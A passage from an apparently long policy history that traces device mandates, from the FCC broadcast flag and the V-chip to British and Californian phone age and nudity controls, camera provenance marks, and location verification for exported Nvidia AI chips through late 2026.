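Supporters of the flag, among them Stevens and other senators, turned to the FCC. The commission asked for comments in August 2002 and received thousands, according to *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling that ended the scheme. In November 2003 the FCC required all devices made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including computers with tuners, to comply with the flag.

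The commission conceded that widespread redistribution of high-quality broadcasts was "not imminent", but thought that waiting would endanger free television. Opponents replied that the internet was too slow for large-scale copying of such programmes. Both claims could be true, since connections were improving. But the flag's analog gap suggests that it would not have worked well even with faster connections.

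Two commissioners dissented in part because broadcasters could flag programmes already in the public domain. One of them, Michael Copps, also objected that broadcasters could flag news. The encoding rules of 1998 had barred studios from using copy controls on free broadcasts, but the FCC set no comparable limit on the flag. A third commissioner, Kathleen Abernathy, voted for the rule but doubted that the FCC had the power to make it without Congress.

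### Why the court struck it down

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers sued. They first had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members. A librarian at North Carolina State University described helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language television show online for a distance-learning class. The court accepted that the flag would probably prevent this lawful use.

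No statute gave the FCC explicit authority over what a receiver does with a programme, so the agency relied on its ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to regulate matters Congress has not specifically mentioned. The power applies only if the subject falls within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire or radio and the rule helps the FCC carry out a duty Congress has given it.

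The FCC argued that its authority had always covered television sets, because the Communications Act of 1934 defines communication to include the "apparatus" used to receive it. The agency also argued that the flag would help the move to digital broadcasting that Congress wanted.

On 6 May 2005 the court unanimously rejected this reading. The definition covers apparatus only as part of a transmission, so the FCC has general authority over a receiver only while it is receiving a transmission. The flag was not needed to send or receive a programme, and it had no effect until the broadcast was complete. For example, a television that blocks a viewer from sending last night's film over the internet is no longer receiving that film. Because the rule fell outside the FCC's general authority, the court did not need to decide whether the rule would help digital television.

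The court found support in the 1962 television law, which Hollings and Eisner had cited as a precedent for mandates. If the FCC already had power over receivers, Congress would not have needed a law to let it require UHF tuners. Congress had also removed from the bill a clause that would have let the FCC set performance standards for all receivers. In 1980 the same court had stopped the FCC from using the act to demand better UHF reception than existing technology could provide.

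The judges did not rule on the libraries' other arguments, that the flag conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had not justified it. Their decision left Congress free to impose the same rule or authorize the FCC to do so.

### The return to Congress

The ruling came eight weeks before the manufacturing deadline. Stevens said at a later Senate Commerce Committee hearing that electronics firms had already begun developing compliant devices. Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* pointed out that broadcasters could not just start scrambling their signals, because existing digital sets could not unscramble them.

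On 1 May 2006 Stevens introduced S. 2686, a large communications bill (Congressional Research Service, *Digital Television*, 2006). One part would have given the FCC the authority that the court had found it lacked. The Senate's amended version of a House bill, H.R. 5252, contained the same provisions (Congressional Research Service, *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*). The contents list of Stevens's bill also includes a section on digital radio, which extended the plan to another set of devices (U.S. Senate, 2006). Neither bill became law.

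### Separating the causes

The court struck down the flag rule because the FCC lacked legal authority, but that does not explain why the Hollings bill failed, since Congress could have imposed that mandate itself. Congress could also have given the FCC the missing authority with a short provision. If it had done so before the deadline, the flag would probably have taken effect, and many makers were ready to comply.

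The computer industry opposed the Hollings bill more because of its breadth than because of any general objection to mandates. In the same written statement that predicted irreparable damage, Vadasz said there was general agreement that a "very narrow" FCC rule for digital television receivers might be necessary. Intel had helped to develop the technology that such a rule would use. Not everyone supported a narrow rule, though. *CCIA statement on BPDG final report* (Rodger, 2002) shows that the Computer & Communications Industry Association doubted that the 2002 talks were close to agreement.

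The computer industry's political weight mattered once the definition brought it into the fight. Electronics makers had raised many of the same objections to earlier bills, but computer firms could also tell senators that slowing their products would slow the whole economy. Leahy's opposition then denied Hollings the support of the committee responsible for copyright. It is hard to say how much of Leahy's opposition was due to the industry's size and how much to the merits of its argument.

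The disputed consensus did not stop the FCC, which could act despite objections. It mattered more in Congress, where the flag's supporters had no joint industry bill like the one behind the 1992 act. The failure of Stevens's 2006 bill is weaker evidence of this, because the bill also covered sports programming, satellite services and municipal broadband, and could have failed over any of them.

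## Safety controls in household devices: the V-chip, then phones and cameras

Congress never gave the FCC the authority to require the broadcast flag, but it had explicitly authorised another television control, the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating. From 2000 every new set of ordinary size had the chip, but few parents used it. Governments now want safety controls in phones and cameras, and they must decide whether owners should have to switch them on or take steps to switch them off.

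### How the V-chip works

Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required a blocking circuit, the V-chip (V for violence), in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more (Congressional Research Service, 1998). A broadcaster or cable channel sends a short code for the programme's rating along with the picture. In analog broadcasts the code travelled with the closed captions, in the same gap between pictures that Macrovision used.

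To use the V-chip, a parent enters a password with the remote control and chooses which ratings to block. The television reads each programme's rating code and hides any programme with a blocked rating. Using the chip is optional, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) noted, so a new television blocks nothing until a parent sets it up.

Like a copy control, the V-chip responds to a mark, but the owner of the set decides whether the chip does so. Buyers therefore had no reason to avoid a set with a V-chip, whereas they might avoid a recorder that blocked copying.

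### Ratings and deadlines

The ratings were harder to negotiate, because broadcasters did not want the government to judge their programmes. The act gave the television industry a year to write its own ratings and agree to transmit them. If the FCC found the result unacceptable, it could issue guidelines itself. Senator Hollings later proposed a similar threat for copy controls, but the V-chip act required much less of the industry, which kept control of the ratings and did not have to stop anyone from watching.

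The industry's first proposal rated programmes only by the age of the viewer. Parents' groups complained that they could not tell from an age rating whether a programme contained violence or sex, and the industry added letters for each in August 1997. In March 1998 the FCC accepted the revised ratings and made no finding on the earlier version. The system remained voluntary, and the cable network BET used no ratings.

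Set makers mainly wanted time. The FCC's draft of September 1997 would have required the chip in half of their models by July 1998 and in all of them a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Releases Its Plan for Phasing In Television V-Chip* (1997). The final rule moved these dates to July 1999 and January 2000. "We listened to their concerns about timing," said FCC chairman William Kennard, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings*. The delay let makers add the chip as they redesigned their sets, and the requirement then applied to all of them equally.

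The rule also covers personal computers, but only those that can receive television broadcasts (FCC, *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*, 2018). The Hollings bill was broader, and computer firms fought it for that reason.

### How many parents used it

The best early evidence of how parents used the V-chip is the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001), a telephone survey of 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17 between 7 May and 6 June 2001. It found that 40 per cent of parents owned a television with the chip, and that 17 per cent of those owners, or 7 per cent of all parents, used it to block programmes. The margin of error for the whole sample was 4 percentage points.

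The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that 53 per cent of parents with a V-chip set did not know it had the chip, and that nearly two-thirds of those who knew did not use it. CBS News applied the 53 per cent to parents who had bought a set since January 2000. The two groups may be much the same, since every new set of the size covered by the mandate had the chip by then. Of the 800 parents surveyed, about 320 owned a chip, 150 knew they did and 54 used it.

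Victoria Rideout, a vice president of the foundation, explained the lack of awareness by saying that "no one stands to profit from it and from marketing it". The law required manufacturers to install the chip, but they had no commercial reason to publicize it.

Lack of awareness was only part of the problem, since most parents who knew about the chip left it off. Some probably did not need it, because their children were older or watched television with their parents. More parents used the ratings than the chip. In the same survey, 56 per cent had used the ratings to choose programmes, although two in five called them inaccurate.

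The 2001 survey came only 18 months after the final deadline, so use could still grow. By the next survey, of 1,001 parents in July and August 2004, 15 per cent had used the chip. According to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Media and Public Policy* (2004), 60 per cent were very concerned about how much sex their children saw on television and 53 per cent about violence, so lack of concern cannot explain the low figure.

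### Britain's plan for phones

The British government wants a control that needs no action from parents. On 8 June 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images and said "we will change the law" if they did not act (South China Morning Post, *UK's Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months to stop kids sending nude*, 2026). The two firms make the operating systems on nearly all phones, so the government could negotiate with them alone.

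The talks did not produce a deal. On 9 September, Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, announced that the companies had moved, but "not far enough or fast enough", and that the government would legislate. It gave no date for a bill, and promised to reassess the need for one if the companies acted first. The announcement, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), sets three principles:

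- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image, whether with the camera or in another company's app.
- The detection filter must be on by default, so that parents need do nothing.
- Only an adult who has passed a robust age check may remove the block.

The second principle avoids the V-chip's main weakness, but the third moves the burden to adults, who would have to prove their age to use their own phones without the filter. The government's plan therefore needs both nudity detection and age verification.

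A nudity detector is a program trained on labelled pictures to estimate how likely a new picture is to show a naked person. The phone blocks a picture if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more nude images but also blocks more holiday photographs, medical pictures and works of art. Suppose a detector wrongly blocks one innocent picture in a thousand. On a phone that handles 100 innocent pictures a day, it would make one such mistake every ten days, and on ten million such phones, a million a day. Raising the threshold would reduce those mistakes but let more nude images through, so no detector is likely to satisfy the government's demand that such images be "impossible".

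Age checks have a similar margin of error. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents firms that sell such checks, said in evidence on an earlier Californian bill that software could estimate a person's age from a selfie with an average error of about a year and a half. To keep children out, a service would typically accept only people whose estimated age was several years over 18, for example 23. Younger adults would need another method, such as an identity document or a bank's confirmation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2025) quotes this evidence.

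Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child-safety groups support the British plan and privacy experts warn that it amounts to scanning. To block pictures in every app, the phone has to examine them before a messaging app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Supporters can reply that the phone does this itself and need not send the picture anywhere, and none of the three principles requires it to report what it finds. Critics can answer that once every phone had the software, a later government could require reporting or extend the blocking to other kinds of image. Opponents of the Clipper chip similarly feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

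The government cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. Its service for children who want an image removed received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect greater awareness of the service. The charity also found that 91 per cent of the abuse reports it handled in 2024 included images that children had made of themselves, often after being pressured or deceived. That figure is better evidence for a control in the camera, because it suggests that abuse images are often taken on the child's own device.

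### Apple's abandoned scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple had announced a different kind of detection. iPhones would check photographs before uploading them to its iCloud storage service, by reducing each one to a short code, or hash, and comparing it with hashes of abuse images that child-protection organisations had already identified. If an account had about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review them and report confirmed cases. The system could not recognise new images, so it would have done little about pictures that children had just taken.

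Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and made harmless pictures whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. Apple replied that its later checks would catch such false matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups were more concerned that a government could order the company to add other images to the list, such as political material. Apple said it would refuse. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, but kept a separate feature that warns children about nudity in messages and reports nothing to Apple.

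The British plan resembles this surviving feature more than the one Apple dropped, because it blocks images on the phone and does not require a report. But Apple introduced its feature by choice and could decide where it ran and how often it made mistakes.

### California's age signal

California imposed a milder duty with the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account on a new phone, tablet or computer, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request this bracket, which the act calls a signal.

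The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. This matters because California restricts the sale of children's personal data only when a business has actual knowledge of their age. If the developer has its own clear and convincing information that contradicts the signal, it must act on that information instead. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

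The bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, changed it a good deal in order to pass it:

| Version | Who had to supply the signal | Age brackets | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Makers of devices and operating systems, and app stores | Six | Parental consent for app downloads by under-16s; parental controls in apps |
| August 2025 | The same | Six | No consent duty; apps could presume the signal was accurate |
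| October 2025, as enacted | Operating system providers | Four | Apps must act on clear contrary information |
| September 2026, as amended | The same, except providers of open-source systems | Four | App stores must pass on the signal |

Lenovo, which sells computers that mostly run other firms' operating systems, opposed the bill in late August 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025). On 5 September the Senate removed device makers from the bill, and five days later the committee's next analysis listed Lenovo as a supporter. The Senate changed other terms on the same day, but Lenovo most likely switched because the bill no longer imposed a duty on its business. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, still opposed the bill.

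### Why large firms supported it

Google, Meta and OpenAI backed the bill while Apple stayed silent, according to *California age verification bill backed by Google, Meta, OpenAI heads to Newsom* (2025). The backers' motives are easier to infer from their other choices than from their public praise.

Utah and Texas had already passed stricter laws. These require app stores to verify ages and block minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. Google runs an app store, so complying with such a law would take much more work than asking one question at setup. Google and Meta argued that California's approach was more balanced and protected privacy better because it didn't require parental consent or a photo of an identity document. A national company also benefits if later states copy the milder law.

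Google and Apple had proposed their own age signals in early 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Age verification providers criticize Calif. bill on age assurance signals* (2025), so the bill asked Google for something close to what it had already offered. Apple also owned an operating system and an app store and was in much the same position, which makes its silence harder to explain.

Meta, by contrast, wanted app stores and operating systems to check users' ages, as several states were requiring social media companies to do it themselves. Each firm described the part of the bill that put a duty on the other. Meta vice president Dan Sachs praised the bill for centralising age checks in app stores and operating systems, in the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025). Google's Kareem Ghanem called child safety "a shared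 responsibility across the ecosystem".

The act also shields operating system providers and app stores that comply in good faith from liability for a wrong signal or for what a developer does with it. The version in CalMatters (2026) gives developers who comply in good faith similar protection against wrong signals. Developers had less protection when Meta declared its support, because the Senate had just removed the presumption that the signal was accurate, so the shield helps explain Google's support more than Meta's.

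### Objections to the age signal

The Age Verification Providers Association complained that the bill "does not require any degree of age assurance". The association's members sell age checks and would gain from a stricter law, but the criticism is accurate. Nobody checks the age the account holder enters, so a child who sets up a phone alone can claim to be 30. A state committee described the signal as "tamper-resistant", which can only mean that users cannot easily change it once the age has been entered.

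The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) argued that stronger checks have drawbacks too, because checking documents would require people to send them to dozens of companies, and estimating age from faces or behaviour needs a lot of data and is least accurate near the age limits. The Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s Digital Age Assurance Act* defended self-declared ages on similar grounds, although it objected to putting the signal in all devices. The act improves on a birth-date box on each website by letting a parent answer once, at setup, for every app. It will work best for young children whose parents set up their devices, and worst for teenagers who set up their own.

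Groups that otherwise disagree objected to the bill on privacy grounds. The Chamber of Progress warned that it could push app stores to collect more data and could expose LGBTQ teenagers to hostile parents. The consent rules that would have given parents most of that power were removed before the bill passed. Writing for EFF, Tsukayama (2026) argued in *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* that the enacted law still threatened privacy and free speech. The law partly addresses this objection by limiting the signal to an age bracket and forbidding companies to share it for other purposes.

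Newsom signed the act but asked legislators to address complaints from streaming services and video game companies, whose family accounts work across several devices. Wicks responded with AB 1856. The Motion Picture Association, whose members had spent decades asking for mandates on other firms' devices, opposed the bill because it did not go far enough to help streaming services. The association wanted family services to rely on the ages in their own accounts. Wicks refused to exempt these services but let ages that parents enter on subaccounts override the signal.

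AB 1856 would also have extended the act to browsers and websites. Alajaji (2026) reported in July, in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, that the legislature had dropped that extension and EFF had withdrawn its opposition. The final version, which became law on 10 September 2026, exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets users copy, change and pass it on. The exemption resolves a problem that free software had also posed for the broadcast flag, but it lets anyone willing to install such a system avoid the act's requirements.

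### Marks of origin from cameras

AB 853, which Newsom also signed in October 2025, requires device makers to help people tell where photographs, videos and sound recordings came from. It covers cameras, phones with cameras or microphones, and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. These devices must offer to embed a hidden record of the manufacturer, device and time in each recording or photograph, and must do so by default. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

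The most likely standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony. The camera computes a short code from the picture and signs it, together with the record, using a secret key inside the device. Software can then check the signature to detect any later change. Some makers adopted the method before the law required it, including Leica in a camera sold in 2023 and Google in the Pixel 10 phone in 2025. For them, the mandate mainly ensures that competitors bear the same cost.

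A mark is useful only if someone reads it, a problem record companies had faced with copy controls. From 2027, AB 853 therefore also requires social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for such records, show people what they contain and avoid knowingly removing them.

Accuracy is again the main technical objection. In September 2025 a photographer found that a feature for combining exposures could be used to make one Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Someone can also use a genuine camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen, and the new photograph will carry a valid record of when it was taken and by what device. A missing record also proves little, because existing cameras will remain in use for years and people can remove records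 by taking a screenshot.

The privacy risk is greatest for people who photograph abuses by governments or employers, because the required record includes the device model and exact time, which may help identify them. The record does not include the photographer's name, and users can turn it off. Turning it off protects a witness, but it also lets someone who wants to deceive others publish a picture without the record.

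## Location checks in AI chips, 2025 to 2026

Location verification concerns where a device is, unlike the rules for phones and cameras, which concern what people do with it. It would show, for example, whether an AI chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is still there or has gone on to China. Since May 2025, Congress has been considering a law to make such checks compulsory. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, resisted for more than a year, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some customers to run a location check.

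### How the chips get to China

Smugglers usually evade American export controls after the chips have lawfully left the United States. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips, or as many as 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

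By 2025 there was plenty of evidence that restricted AI chips were reaching China. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold the H100, a restricted Nvidia chip. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months through Southeast Asian ports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow chips through so many companies and countries. The government would benefit from a check that it could repeat after the sale without inspecting the chips in person.

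### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

Each modern Nvidia data-centre chip contains a secret key that it can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed a message. The leading proposal for location checks measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to arrive, and uses the speed of light to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

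Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Each additional millisecond of delay allows another 100 km. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

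Real replies are slower than this minimum because cables do not run in straight lines, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, and a smuggler can only add to them. An honest owner with a slow connection may therefore fail the check, but a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply fast enough to pass it.

How well the method works depends on geography. The approximate distances below run from each city to the nearest point in mainland China or on the island of Hainan.

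| Landmark | Distance to China | Slowest reply that still rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 2,250 km | 22 milliseconds |
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 19 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,870 km | 18 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds |

If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign, that delay is counted as travel time, and the circle around the landmark is drawn 500 km too wide. The error hardly matters in Singapore, but in Hanoi every chip would fail, even one in the same building as the landmark, because the circle would extend into China. The method therefore suits Malaysia and Singapore, through which much of the known smuggling has passed, but works badly in countries that border China.

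Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The timed reply is also more private because it reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing.

Location checks appear to cost little. Research at IAPS suggests that updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs them, might cost less than a million dollars. The institute also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so new servers may not be needed.

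### What the check would miss

The check relies on the chip's key staying secret. If a computer in Singapore forwarded the landmark's question to a chip in Shenzhen, the reply would arrive too late to pass the check. But if someone had extracted the key, the computer could sign the answer itself, and the chip would appear to be in Singapore. Extracting a key from a well-protected chip is difficult, but smugglers have physical access to the chip and as much time as they need. A method that worked on one chip might also work on a shipment of 10,000.

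Smugglers can also disconnect the chip. The check then shows that the chip has stopped responding, but not where it is, and legally held chips also stop responding when they break or their owners switch them off. Suppose a government monitors 100,000 exported chips, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them to China and disconnected them, and 2 per cent of the rest are not responding on a given day. About 2,980 chips would be unresponsive, and only a third of those would be in China. Inspectors could do better by looking for patterns, such as one customer's chips all going offline in the same week, but someone would still have to check in person.

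A chip can also serve a Chinese company without leaving Malaysia. Senators have complained that Chinese developers rent time on advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A location check would not detect this, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it.

### Proposals to do more on the chip

The same signing key could support more intrusive controls, such as usage metering, in which the chip counts the computation it performs and signs the total. A regulator could then learn that a group of chips had done enough work to train a large AI model, whoever owned them.

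A stricter version ties the meter to a licence. The chip would run at full speed only until it had used up a signed allowance, which the issuer would renew after an inspection, for example. A smuggled chip would eventually slow down or stop without anyone having to find it. This would be much more effective than a location check, and critics call this kind of control a kill switch.

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Its designers include James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute. FlexHEG would seal the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor would enforce signed rules, such as a limit on how much computation a training run may use without authorisation, and would erase its keys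 if someone opened the enclosure. Governments could agree on new rules after the chips had been sold. The designers want the processor to be open to inspection so that countries could check that it had no hidden functions.

These ideas are at very different stages. A timed location check needs a firmware update and some servers. Metering and licensing can build on security features that chips already have, but those features mostly protect the owner against outsiders, while a licence has to work even if the owner tries to get around it. FlexHEG needs new hardware and so far exists only as designs and prototypes. Several of the objections to location checks are really objections to the later proposals.

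### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The sponsors of the House version included Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. Like the Hollings bill on computers, the act was not based on an agreement with the manufacturers.

The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification in every controlled chip before export. It allowed any technique that was feasible at the time. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

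The bill's second stage was less definite and probably more alarming to chip makers. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments were to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and, close to a kill switch, ways to change how illegally acquired chips worked. The government could then make such mechanisms compulsory, though the bill itself did not require a kill switch.

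The chipmakers got little in return. Officials were to recommend ways of relaxing export controls on chips with the new mechanisms, which might have opened more countries to Nvidia. A recommendation is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits that recorder makers won in 1992, and Nvidia faced no such lawsuits.

Critics disputed the deadline early on, saying that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Petrie replied that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contained the necessary key, and IAPS thought the work might take as little as six months. Both claims can be right, because a timed check through firmware needs no new design, but protection against a smuggler with laboratory equipment might.

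In July 2025 the White House gave the bill some support when it asked officials, in its AI Action Plan, to look into location checks for advanced AI chips. The same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill's "burdensome" requirements and ask for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The 1988 test of Copycode is a good precedent for such a review, but an open-ended review would also have delayed the law, and the industry groups stood to benefit from the delay.

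### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia at first denied the problem. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025.

Nvidia made its public case against controls in August 2025, in a post by its chief security officer. He argued that any built-in way to disable or enter a chip would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could find, and that no such feature could be open only to the right people. He cited the Clipper chip as proof that the idea had already failed. He distinguished these controls, which someone else fixes in the hardware, from features that let owners choose to have a lost phone located or wiped.

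The replies from the bill's supporters are strong for a timed check, which needs no backdoor and no means of shutting the chip down. A landmark server needs only a public key, which it can use only to recognise a signature, whereas under Clipper the government would have held keys that opened private calls. A spy who stole the landmark's records would learn roughly where some chips were, which is sensitive, but would not gain access to the chips.

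Nvidia's argument is stronger against licensing or remote disabling than against location checks. A system that can turn off smuggled chips can also turn off lawful ones, by mistake or through an attack, and many businesses now depend on those lawful chips. The bill's second stage pointed toward such controls, so Nvidia had some reason to treat the location check as a first step toward them.

Nvidia's other argument concerned trust abroad. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, citing calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia's post appeared a few days later. The episode showed that a proposal could damage sales before any chip carried the feature. But China was also trying to replace foreign chips with its own, and reportedly planned to triple its output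 of AI chips within a year, so its regulators had a motive to cast doubt on Nvidia anyway.

The argument against location checks depends more on foreign buyers whom Washington wants to use American technology. If they distrusted tracked chips, they might turn to the Chinese maker Huawei. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limited the threat. Neither Nvidia nor its opponents could show how many customers, if any, would leave. American software firms also predicted that foreign buyers would leave when they fought key escrow in the 1990s, and nobody examined the prediction closely then either.

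### A looser bill and a friendlier White House

The government's interest in restricting sales weakened during 2025. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that the White House had begun to prioritize American firms' market share. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that location checks make sense only if the government cares about keeping chips from China, and he doubted that it would for much longer.

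ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell, remained off limits, so smuggling was still profitable.

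In 2025 Nvidia also lobbied Congress, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, another measure on chip exports, and kept it out of the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks later put the cost of that campaign at $5 million.

The Chip Security Act survived in a looser form. The House committee's March 2026 version allowed a choice of ways to track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of the buyer's premises, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chip as the options. The toughest option, the signal or ping, would require a chip to report its location when it comes online.

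This is a large concession, because the bill would no longer necessarily impose a technical mandate. Inspecting a warehouse or signing a statement doesn't require building anything into a device. The options also differ greatly in value. A shell company set up to smuggle chips would sign an attestation as readily as it signed the import papers. An inspection is better evidence, but it requires the customer to let inspectors in.

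In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still objected to the bill's tracking mandates, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A compulsory scheme covering every exported chip was indeed new and untested, but "infeasible" was harder to defend, because inspections and signed statements were plainly possible and Nvidia had already announced software that could show where its chips were.

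### Fleet Intelligence and a private concession

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional software tool, in December 2025. Its stated purpose was to let customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. The data it collected could also indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

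Foster described a franker conversation with Nvidia in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said the company's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions in the bill and told him that Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements. He said they put nothing in writing, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

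Foster's account is limited evidence. He sponsors the bill, was recalling unrecorded talks, and did not ask why the company had not adopted such tools voluntarily. It is also unclear which of the options the representatives had in mind, and an engineer who thinks a ping is easy to send may not think it is hard to defeat. Still, his account fits what was already public, which is that the signing key was in the chips and Nvidia had built software that could report their location. A government laboratory could settle the remaining question of how well the check stands up to smugglers who have the chip and want to fake its location.

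Foster, who had worked with Nvidia on the milder measure, also told the magazine that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the system would verify it before a chip could connect. This is close to the licensing proposal described above, and it partly supports Nvidia's fear that one control would lead to another.

### The scandal

Jensen Huang resigned on the day the interview appeared. He had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. He later told senators that he had never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a Chinese agent. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman,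 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the first policy response, a Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November on remote access, the gap that location checks cannot close. The department argued that Chinese firms could get round the export controls by buying computing services from data centres in third countries. The administration was not preparing a general crackdown, however. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

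Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after senior officials gave it assurances about national security. A week later the company announced its new checks. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that firms outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") will have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS. The company also said it would hire a chief compliance officer from outside and appoint a vice president for intelligence and national security work.

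The requirement covers the customers most like Megaspeed, but not American cloud companies operating abroad or, so far as Nvidia has announced, overseas buyers that are not neoclouds. Nvidia made the rule itself and enforces it through its own sales, using software it wrote. The company can narrow or withdraw the rule, which does not bind AMD, the other large American maker of AI chips.

### Huang's testimony

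The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", as Hendrix (2026) puts it in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang now acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled to China. He thought the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and maintained that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

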